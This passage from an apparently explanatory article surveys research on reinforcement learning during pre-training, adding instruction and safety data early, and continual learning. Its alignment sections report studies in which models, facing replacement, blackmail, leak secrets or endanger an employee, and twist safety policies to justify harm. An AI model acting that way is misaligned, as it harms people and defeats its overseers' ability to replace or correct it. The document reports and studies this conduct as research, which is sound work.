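Training only on right answers therefore raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified model as long as written-out solutions are not exponentially rare in the training data.

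When RL started too early, the model's answers grew longer but it could still fail to learn the task. The formula suggests this is because a model that hasn't yet mastered the individual steps gets its long answers right only half the time too, so selecting right answers doesn't favour the correct method. This is compatible with the Harvard result, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics can already produce some sound solutions after 4 billion tokens.

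A checkpoint's initial success rate is not enough to predict whether RL will work. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran RL from public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

In another test, they trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers, with rewards assigned at random. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the pre-trained checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, and the mid-trained checkpoint gained 4.5. When the mid-trained checkpoint had written them, the gains were 2.9 points for the pre-trained checkpoint and 13.7 for the mid-trained one. In its best run, the mid-trained checkpoint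 went from 13.5% to 80%. Because the rewards were random, they cannot have taught the model arithmetic. The model must already have had most of the ability it needed, and a short period of mid-training had made that ability much easier to bring out.

Other evidence suggests that the training text affects how well RL works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier study, OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose mid-training had contained much less reasoning. Coverage may reveal some differences in readiness for later training that pass@1 misses. In robot control, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher coverage gained more from later training.

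### What early RL preserves and what it costs

SFT lowered the Harvard checkpoints' scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. However, the settings favoured RL, because SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher and the RL runs included a small penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. Rofin's experiments suggest that SFT with smaller steps would have done less damage.

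RL also widened coverage when it started directly from a checkpoint, raising both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing that other researchers have blamed on RL. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because coverage also narrowed in Yue's mathematics models, which went straight from pre-training to RL. Half-trained models solve so few problems, even in 32 attempts, that they have plenty of room to improve, and this may account for more of the difference.

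The team then tried using SFT and RL in the same update. Starting from the same weights, the program works out one step from a batch of RL rollouts and another from a batch of SFT examples, and averages them:

Change in weights = ½ · (RL step + SFT step)

Each kind of training has its own optimiser to compute its step. Standard optimisers adjust step size according to recent gradients, so if the two shared one, the larger gradients would distort the steps for the other kind of training. Among recipes with one worked solution per problem, averaging gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint tested, with no loss of general ability. But pass@1 was lower than with RL alone or SFT alone, so averaging is a worse choice for anyone who wants a single answer. It might suit a model that will have more RL later, since solving more problems within 32 attempts gives RL more correct answers to reinforce.

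None of the checkpoints went back to pre-training after RL. The study therefore shows that RL can work early, but gives a developer little reason to use it then. Pre-training on tens of billions more tokens might erase what the model learned from RL, or the model might learn more from those tokens than it would have without RL. The experiments did not test which. RL was also slow. A run took several days, as did pre-training the model, while SFT took a few hours.

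### Guessing the next token after reasoning

Plain text offers a free substitute for expensive practice problems, since every passage contains its own continuation. At Microsoft Research, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, gave a model the beginning of a passage, let it reason, and had it write down a guess at what came next. The reward is

R = 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise

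A guess may be longer than one token if all of it is right. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training then works as in ordinary RL.

Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a small model first selected the positions where its predictions were uncertain. The main run used 256 of these positions per update for 1,000 updates, drawn from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The total, about 256,000 positions, is a tiny fraction of the tokens in one pre-training update of MAI-Thinking-1.

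The starting model had 14 billion weights and had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Without reasoning first, it correctly predicted 41.6% of the easiest group of selected tokens and 20.4% of the hardest. With reasoning, its accuracy fell to 3.3% and 1.4%, because it had not been trained on this task. After training, it reached 45.1% and 23.8% with reasoning. Scores on ordinary tests also rose modestly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score with reasoning rose from 68.9% before the training to 71.1% after it.

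Dong and colleagues then gave the model a short round of ordinary RL on mathematics. It scored 58.3% afterwards, compared with 52.7% for the model without the new training. Most of that lead existed before this round, when the scores were 56.3% and 51.2%. A third model, which had continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, scored only 13.0%. That result is weak evidence about pre-training in general, because training on that text had damaged the model's reasoning before RL began.

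Despite its name, the experiment took place after pre-training. The Microsoft team acknowledges that it started from a reasoning model and used almost only mathematical text, so the result does not show whether a base model could learn this way from ordinary web pages.

### Rewarding a better prediction

An exact match is a crude test of reasoning, because a chain of thought might double the probability of the right token and still receive no reward if the model happens to output a different one. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Nvidia, instead rewards a chain of thought for how much it raises that probability.

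The model reads the context and writes a chain of thought, c. The program then inserts the real next token and calculates how probable the model considers it after that reasoning. A second copy of the model calculates the probability from the context alone. The reward is the difference between the logarithms:

R(c) = log p(next token | context, c) − log p̄(next token | context)

Here p is the current model and p̄ is the second copy. After every update, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current model's. A fixed copy would become too easy to beat, but according to the team, following the model too closely would shrink the rewards towards zero.

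The reward, averaged over the training text, equals how much reasoning lowers the next-token loss compared with the copy. The model is therefore still trained to predict text well, but it learns to do so by reasoning. Only the chain-of-thought tokens receive a gradient, and the ordinary next-token loss is not part of the training objective.

For each position the model writes several chains of thought, and the program compares their rewards. With G of them, the weight of each in the update is

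A = G/(G − 1) · (R − average R)

Suppose the copy gives the right token a probability of 20%, and the model writes four chains of thought:

| Chain of thought | Probability of the right token | Reward | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | +0.69 | +0.85 |
| B | 25% | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| C | 20% | 0 | −0.07 |
| D | 10% | −0.69 | −1.00 |

Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. With Microsoft's reward, each attempt would end in a single guess, and if all four guesses were wrong, the model would learn nothing.

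A harmful chain of thought can also get a positive weight. In the paper's example, four chains with equal probabilities have rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, so all of them make the prediction worse. One update raises the probability of the −0.3 chain from 25% to 29%. This still improves the average reward, because the added probability comes from chains with lower rewards.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues could in theory apply the reward at every position, but that would take an enormous amount of compute, so they chose one random token per document. They tested the method on a finished base model, Qwen3 1.7B, and on a late checkpoint of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B. They then gave each model and its counterpart trained without the method the same SFT and RL.

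| Model and training | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, more next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, next-token training to 20 trillion tokens | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP from 19.8 trillion tokens | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The Nemotron model's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training. The ordinary model was ahead on science questions, by 66.9 to 64.8, when the test averaged four sampled answers. Much of the original lead probably came from learning to reason before answering, which post-training teaches anyway. A lead of two or three points is still useful if it lasts through the much longer RL runs that developers now use.

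Extra compute doesn't explain the gains RLP showed before post-training. By the team's count, RLP on 170 million tokens took about as much compute as next-token training on 6 billion. Qwen3 1.7B's average score rose from 34.2 to 43.4 with RLP, and to 38.0 with next-token training. But the team did not post-train these two models. It also did not use the same amount of compute for ordinary RL with checkable answers, which a developer would probably do instead.

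The most relevant test of early RL used a Nemotron checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through pre-training. RLP on 1 billion tokens raised its overall average from 12.1 to 24.1. Its mathematics average rose from 21.9 to 50.1, and its science average on sampled answers rose from 5.7 to 12.0. The test had no baseline trained with equal compute, and pre-training did not resume afterwards. The best final results came from using RLP late.

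### Predicting sentences

Token-by-token prediction can waste reasoning on details of wording. At Tencent, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had the model predict a whole sentence, and a judge model checked whether it meant the same as the real text. In one version of the task the model sees only what comes before the missing sentence. In the other it also sees the sentence after it. The objective is

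J = E[R for the next sentence] + λ · E[R for a missing middle sentence]

where λ is between 0 and 1, and R is 1 if the judge accepts the prediction and 0 if it does not.

At first the judge accepted a prediction only if it matched exactly one sentence in meaning. This worked poorly because sentences vary in how much they contain, from a single formula to the whole solution to a subproblem, so a sensible prediction often went beyond the sentence it was compared with. The team then had the judge check whether the prediction matched the beginning of a longer passage, made up of several sentences of the real continuation. Training became more stable, the model wrote longer answers, and its mathematics scores improved.

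A base model could not follow the instructions for this task, so it needed SFT first. The new training then raised Qwen3 4B's score from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME. The share of AIME problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts also rose, from 40.3% to 45.3%.

Ordinary RL on mathematics did just as well on the same AIME problems, at 27.6%. Using both methods gave 29.9%, so the text-based training added 2.3 points, less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The mathematics runs also used selected question-and-answer data, so the gain is harder to attribute to plain text. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with next-token training using the same amount of compute.

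Researchers have also tried other ways of scoring a continuation. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares the model's internal activity on the predicted text with its activity on the real text, and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) discusses judging the quality of whole continuations during pre-training.

### Shorter reasoning and ordinary prediction together

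Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, tried to make Microsoft's method cheaper. They also gave it what is probably a more accurate name, since the models involved have already finished pre-training. Their reward combines accuracy and length:

R = (1 − w) · R(match) + w · R(length)

The match reward is 1 for the right token and 0 otherwise. The length reward is highest when the reasoning uses exactly its budget of tokens, and falls evenly to zero at no tokens or twice the budget. The budget shrinks during training:

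Budget = 800 · 0.2^(t/T)

where t is the current update and T the total number. It therefore falls from 800 tokens to 358 at the halfway point and 160 at the end. Training also moves gradually from easier to harder tokens.

Only a small share of tokens get this treatment. The model learns from all the others in the usual way, through a combined loss:

Loss = RL loss + 0.1 · next-token loss

Tian and colleagues started from the same 14-billion-weight model as the Microsoft team and reached an average accuracy of 46.9% on selected tokens, compared with 35.9% when they ran Microsoft's method, a relative improvement of 31%. The paper's headline figure of 65% compares models with different starting points. The average chain of thought was also shorter, at 188 tokens instead of 872.

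The RL part may account for only some of the improvement. Without the next-token loss, accuracy fell to 33.8%, below that of Microsoft's method. The paper has no run with the next-token loss alone, so it is hard to say how much the reasoning contributed.

After another round of RL on mathematics, the model scored 54.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original model without the extra stage. Microsoft's method scored 48.5%, worse than leaving the stage out. Dong and colleagues had found that it did better than leaving the stage out, but their test used only 256 training problems and 200 test problems. The benefit for later RL seems to depend a good deal on the details.

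### The price of a token

These methods solve the shortage of practice problems, but they make learning from each piece of text extremely expensive. As Hatamizadeh and colleagues note, generating a token takes about two calculations per weight and training on one takes about six. Ordinary pre-training needs only the six. RL has to generate every token of the reasoning and then train on it, which makes eight. Multiplying by the number and length of the attempts gives a rough cost for each prediction:

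| Method | Attempts per prediction | Tokens per attempt | Cost compared with one token of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 8 | 872 on average | about 9,300 times |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 16 | up to 2,048 | up to 44,000 times |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | up to 8,192 | up to 87,000 times, for a whole sentence |
| Tian and colleagues | 8 | 188 on average | about 2,000 times |

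The table leaves out the compute needed to read the context and run the judge. If each prediction takes 9,300 times the normal compute, 3.2 billion predictions would use as much as pre-training on 30 trillion tokens. Developers could therefore apply these methods only to a very small sample of their text, and most of the model's knowledge would still have to come from ordinary prediction.

The Nvidia team also reports that an RLP update took only 2.25 times as long as an SFT update. That test used documents of about 32,000 tokens, roughly the combined length of 16 full chains of thought. The main experiments used documents of at most 2,048 tokens, so the chains of thought made up a far larger share of the work.

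Shortening the reasoning helps only up to a point. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited chains of thought to 64 tokens, the model's average score fell from 34.0 before RLP to 11.5 after it. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the score rose to 42.2. Tian's model still worked with fewer than 200 tokens, but it had already learned to reason and it reached that length gradually.

None of the four teams reports using its method in a large released model. In the detailed recipes that developers published in 2026, RL still comes after next-token training. Microsoft began RL on MAI-Thinking-1 only after mid-training, a year after its researchers had proposed moving RL earlier. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more conventional sequence, with RL on checkable answers last, after SFT. The leading American laboratories publish much less about their training, so they may have tried something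 similar without reporting it.

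## Moving instruction, reasoning and safety data into pre-training

Developers can also keep the pre-training method and change the data. They usually add instructions, worked reasoning and examples of good conduct in post-training, but these are all text, so next-token prediction works on them too. Moving this data into pre-training is the least radical alternative, and developers of large released models already do it.

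### Practice questions among the web pages

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists three categories of "SFT-style" examples in its pre-training data, for code, science and general subjects. Nvidia's model has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. Web text, including synthetic versions of web pages, made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, when the team prioritized quality over variety.

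Nvidia added several new collections of questions and answers for this model. The team made the largest type by generating new questions with the same structure, difficulty and answer format as training questions from many public datasets. It excluded the datasets' test questions. For another collection, language models extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and wrote a question about each fact.

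The team tested the first kind by training an existing checkpoint on 100 billion more tokens. Adding the new questions raised the score on the science test GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9. The score on MMLU-Pro rose only from 64.8 to 66.6, and mathematics scores hardly changed. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gives 25%, so a model starting from 30.8 may have gained a good deal just from practice with the format. A similar doubt applies to Nvidia's legal data, which raised the average on a test called LegalBench from 64.6 to 74.7, because one of the legal datasets has LegalBench in its name.

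None of this replaced post-training. By the report's figures, Nemotron 3 Ultra still went through as much as 70 billion tokens of SFT, followed by RL and distillation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the same family, explains that the SFT data used in post-training focus more on agentic tasks than those used in pre-training, and that only the post-training data have markers separating the user's turns from the model's.

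In *The Base Model is Dead*, Varun Singh (2026), who leads pre-training at the developer Arcee AI, treats such recipes as a change in what a base model is for. Despite the title, he thinks developers still need a base model, but he no longer sees it as a general record of human writing. Web text made up roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mixture and about 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's. He wants pre-training to supply the component skills that RL can later combine. This also means that evaluators may no longer have a plain base model to compare with.

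Singh also gives a technical reason, which concerns models built from many experts, such as MAI-Thinking-1. The experts specialise during training, so if post-training suddenly brings very different text, some can get far too many tokens and others too few. Showing the model some of that text earlier gives the routing of tokens to experts time to stabilise.

### Can later training catch up?

Nvidia cites its own earlier experiments as the reason for including SFT-style data. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pre-trained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model got only ordinary text. For the other three, reasoning examples made up 20% of the tokens. The first of these drew them from a varied collection of 336 billion tokens, the second from 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long chains of thought, and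 the third from both. All four models then went through SFT on the carefully chosen examples.

| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average after pre-training | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, then twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Carefully chosen | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The tests after SFT were harder, so scores in the two columns are not comparable.)

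After RL, the model with both kinds of data averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the ordinary one. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. With the same SFT data, the gap was 21 points before RL and 19 points after it, on slightly different tests, so Akter and colleagues' claim that the advantage widens at every stage is a little too strong. For a developer, it is more important that the advantage lasted.

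They also conclude that later training cannot make up for a weak start, because doubling the SFT data did not close the gap. However, the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning examples during pre-training, and the ordinary model did not receive an equal number later. The test shows that doubling the SFT data was not enough, but a much larger amount might still close the gap.

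The variety of reasoning data seems to matter more in pre-training, and its quality more in SFT. The three models with reasoning data in pre-training averaged 45.0 after SFT on the carefully chosen examples and 31.5 after SFT on the varied collection. Doubling the varied SFT data for one model lowered its mathematics average from 28.4 to 23.5. Repetition could also explain why the chosen examples did poorly in pre-training, since the team must have repeated the 1.2 million examples many times to fill 200 billion tokens.

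### Rewriting and judging the next 128 tokens

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, which researchers at Meta published in January 2026 and have since revised, uses a finished model to improve the training text and to grade what the new model writes. Each document is split into 128-token pieces. At each training step, the new model gets the text up to a certain point (the prefix) and has to write the next piece (the suffix).

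A stronger model can write an improved version of the real suffix, and can also compare the original suffix, the rewrite and one or more rollouts from the model in training. Training then either applies the next-token loss to the best candidate or uses the best and worst as a pair for direct preference optimisation. Early in training the rollouts are poor, so the original or the rewrite usually ranks highest. The rollouts rank highest more often as the model improves.

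The prefix stays as it was, even if it is offensive or dangerous. A developer who cleaned up whole documents would have a model that had never seen such text, whereas this model practises steering away from it. The unsafe suffixes need a rewriter that will change them without touching anything else, so the team trained one from Llama 3.1 8B with this reward:

R = 1 for an exact copy of a safe suffix, and 0 for any change to it

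R = ½ · (quality + safety) for a rewrite of an unsafe suffix

In the main experiments, the team continued pre-training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights. Each of 2,000 updates used 256 prefixes with 16 rollouts per prefix, which comes to about 66 million tokens of suffixes. They ran the method separately for quality, factuality and safety.

| Aim and measure | Starting model | More ordinary pre-training | Meta's method |
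|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: how often the judge preferred its text to the starting model's | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality: average of several tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety: average of five tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The headline gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety are relative to the starting model. In points they are 15.3 and 14.2.

These figures came from judging without any rewrites. Adding rewrites to the candidates in the safety run lowered the safety score slightly, to 88.9. But ordinary training on rewritten suffixes, with no rollouts or judge, raised safety to 86.5, about two thirds of the full gain. Quality rose only to 52.7, so a developer mainly interested in safety might reasonably stop at rewriting.

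OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished models, and it had also given the rewards in the quality and factuality runs. Some of the 86.3% may therefore reflect GPT-OSS's particular grading tendencies. Tests with fixed answers show smaller gains. The factuality run raised the score on one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 22.4 to 27.7, and the average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 47.6 to 50.5. The safety result is more independent because a different judge gave the rewards in that run.

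Meta's team also trained the same model from random weights for 21,000 updates, with one rollout per prefix. The judge preferred its text to the original Llama model's in 32.4% of comparisons, compared with 1.3% for ordinary pre-training of the same length. The safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5, but training on rewrites alone reached 96.7. Safety scores for such weak models are hard to interpret, because a model trained on its own rollouts without a judge began to write meaningless strings of words and symbols and scored 99.5.

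The main comparisons end before post-training, so they do not show whether a finished assistant would be more truthful or safer. The team did test reasoning after post-training.

### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

Thinking mid-training has two phases. In the first, GPT-OSS-120B inserts short passages of reasoning into web pages and mathematical text wherever a reader might need a missing step, and the new model trains on the expanded text with the next-token loss. In the second, the new model generates its own reasoning and a continuation of the text, and a judge gives a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the real text well enough. This phase resembles the methods that take their rewards from the text itself, except that the model has already trained on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B.

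The team used Llama 3 8B, partly because it had not gone through mid-training, and gave each version the same RL on mathematics problems afterwards.

| Mid-training | Average of five tests after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| 10.5 billion tokens of the original text | 16.5 |
| 10.5 billion tokens with added thoughts | 34.8 |
| 11 billion tokens, with added thoughts and the RL phase | 38.4 |

The benefit remained after post-training, at least for this model. Most of it came from imitating GPT-OSS, and the RL phase added less than four points. A fairer test would include a model trained on the same number of GPT-OSS's ordinary worked solutions, since any good source of reasoning might help a model that had seen so little reasoning.

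The results for Qwen3 8B support the same conclusion. The base model averaged 59.0 on the five tests. Training on text with added thoughts lowered the average to 42.9, and the RL phase raised it to 59.5. A model that can already reason seems to gain very little from this training.

### Safety lessons during pre-training

Researchers tried to put human preferences into pre-training before reasoning models existed. In 2023 Tomek Korbak and colleagues used automatic scores to tag pieces of training text as good or bad. The model learned what each tag meant, and users could then begin their prompts with the good tag. Sam, Goyal and colleagues note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) that models trained this way produced less toxic text than fine-tuned models did, at a size of about 100 million weights.

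*Safety Pretraining* (2025) kept the tagging and added rewriting. A language model rewrites harmful passages to keep the facts and explain why acting on them would be dangerous. One version presents the passage as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The most harmful passages become dialogues in which a model refuses a request and explains why. Other harmful text gets a warning marker at random places. During generation, a search program called SafeBeam drops any draft in which that marker has become a likely next token.

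Sam and colleagues report that the method made models much more robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data. To test when to introduce the safety material, they pre-trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and added it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until it was added, the models trained only on safe text.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started safety material at 20% or 60% of pre-training complied with the fewest harmful requests, and a middle start was still best after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the models that started at 0% or 20% did best. Only the 20% start did well at all three stages. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best, probably because the model had more practice with the marker. The amount of safety material varied with the timing, so the experiment cannot fully separate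 their effects.

The base model trained without the safety material was the least safe, although its training text was all safe. Text that never mentions a danger also contains no reasons to refuse requests involving it. The safety material did not reduce general ability, as the average score on seven ordinary tests was 37.2% with the material from the start of pre-training and 36.1% without it.

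### Stories about AI

Training text also contains a lot about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or fight their makers. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might learn from those stories how such an assistant behaves. In 2025, Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against the developers' intentions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four models with 6.9 billion weights each, pre-trained on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on 50 billion. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third and fourth, about 1% of the tokens were synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faced a serious choice, behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

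The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. For 2,671 of them, the team had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. It held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with related documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
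| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% don't show a tendency towards misconduct. The evidence that bad stories do harm is therefore weak, and adding more of them made no difference on the held-out scenarios. The drop to 9% and 6% is much stronger evidence of an effect.

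All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the model with good stories 9%. But the model with extra bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps post-training corrects bad conduct more easily when the model has learned clearly what bad conduct is.

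Training on good stories lowered scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four points. It also did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Tice and colleagues did not use RL or test models that act over many steps.

Korbak, by then at OpenAI, led a follow-up that did both, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The team used a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's good stories and another on the same amount of bad ones, and gave a third neither. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the stories' effect.

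On Tice's own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On chat tests, the models with good or bad stories did at least as well as the model with no stories, and the model with bad stories did best on a test of concern for human well-being. The good stories helped more in a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

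OpenAI's researchers suspect that both sets of stories simply made questions of conduct more prominent to the model. They used only one kind of document and added it late, so earlier or more varied material might still work. Their test is still the closest to how developers train reasoning models today, and it suggests that the effect in Tice's experiment is mostly limited to situations like those in the documents.

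### Explaining the rules before the practice

Stories show what a good AI does but explain little about why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on synthetic documents about their model spec, the text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good conduct.

In their simplest experiment, the documents determined what general lesson a model drew from its training examples. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were first trained on different documents about a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preference by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations to prefer those cheeses. Afterward, the first copy also preferred cheaper art and transport, while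 the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

The team then wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. The agents could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. Training on both the documents and conversations with written-out reasoning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Neither stage alone reduced the rate as much. Fine-tuning on the conversations without the documents left it at 48% and 14%, respectively.

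Explaining the values behind the rules also worked better than making the rules more detailed. With a bare list of five rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations reduced it to 2%.

The documents came to only 41 million tokens, and with them Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data for the same result. But the advantage shrank as fine-tuning increased. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, although both versions scored so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them. The researchers suspect that the benefit may not last through heavy reasoning training. Google DeepMind researchers have tried a similar sequence on Gemini 3 Flash, and *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* credits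 the chat fine-tuning with making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations.

The subject of the later training may matter as much as its amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model mid-trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animal welfare. The score fell to 35.7% after SFT on 5,000 general requests for help, but did not change significantly after SFT on 5,000 coding tasks instead (65.2%).

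RL did more damage. On the full set of 114 questions in many languages, the model's score fell from about 44% to 15.4% after RL for helpfulness and to 30.3% after RL on code, so training on code did not preserve the values here. The 44% is inferred from separate scores for English and other languages. The study is small and used a single AI judge, but its result for helpfulness matters because every commercial developer trains for it.

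### The price, the judge and the repair bill

Rewriting takes less compute than RL. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, it needs two calculations per weight to read each original token and two more to write the new one. Training usually takes six, so rewriting increases the compute for pre-training by roughly two thirds. A rewriter ten times larger would need ten times as much extra compute, but a developer can reuse the rewritten text for later models.

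Meta's quality judge compared every pair of rollouts, which meant 120 comparisons for sixteen rollouts. With a prefix of nearly 2,000 tokens, the judge might have to process about 260,000 tokens to grade a 128-token piece of text, unless the software reuses its work on the prefix. When the team instead compared all candidates with a single one, the win rate on ordinary text in the safety run fell from 73.6% to 59.6%. Meta's researchers concede that the method is slower than ordinary pre-training, but expect it to be worthwhile when computing power is plentiful and new text is scarce. They may be right, but they have no comparison with ordinary pre-training at equal compute.

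All these methods also need a good existing model, whose faults the new model can inherit. Before it was trained, Meta's judge tended to favour text that looked complete over text that followed from the prefix. The factuality judge had to treat the human original as true, so an error in a web page could count against a model that got the fact right. In the team's later work, the model learns to judge its own text and soon agrees with a strong outside judge about 89% of the time. Judging then takes less compute, but the outside judge can itself be wrong.

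Training on another model's output can also create legal obligations. Nvidia generated much of its earlier SFT-style collection with Qwen and DeepSeek models, and *EngGPT2* warns that anyone who releases a model trained on that collection takes on obligations under the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Microsoft avoided both problems by keeping generated text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training.

Mistakes in the early data could be harder to repair than mistakes in post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and others in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training was far more robust. This robustness is the main reason to teach values early, but behaviour learned from a bad rule or a biased judge would be equally robust. Repeating Olmo 3's pre-training to correct such a mistake would cost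 about 22 times as much as repeating its SFT, at the Allen Institute's prices.

Adding the material late reduces that risk. Tice and colleagues trained one finished base model on just a billion more tokens, half of them good stories. After post-training, it made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. If the documents turned out to be wrong, a developer who had kept the plain checkpoint could redo only this last step. But OpenAI's results suggest that late additions may also be easier for RL to undo, and nobody has yet run the same long RL on a model that had the stories from the start.

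## Models that keep learning after release

All the methods so far finish training before release. Developers then freeze the weights, so the model can't update them from its work for users. Some researchers want training to continue indefinitely. In the Google paper *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. In their view, a model that learns continually has no separate training and test time, only periods with input and periods without. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks experience gained after release could be the main source of AI progress by the end of 2027.

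### Three things called continual learning

The term "continual learning" has at least three meanings. One is releasing new versions more often, which Lambert expected in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 post on his site Interconnects. As RL runs get longer, a developer can take a checkpoint from a run that is still going, give it preference and safety training, and release it. The Allen Institute did much the same when it extended its best RL run to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Users see steady improvement, but each version's weights stay fixed after release, and it has learned from the developer's tasks rather than from users' tasks.

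Another approach is to keep memory as text. ChatGPT can refer to earlier conversations and avoid a mistake the user has already corrected, without any change to its weights. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) describes agents that store written reflections on their attempts, or keep a growing pool of strategies and add the useful ones to later prompts. This takes little compute, and users can read or delete the notes. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by having one student try it, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played either.

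The third is a model whose weights change because people use it. A narrow form already exists in Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. Patel puts its traffic at more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Learning something different from each workplace is much harder, because a model might see only a few examples of anything there.

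### Work that cannot be replayed

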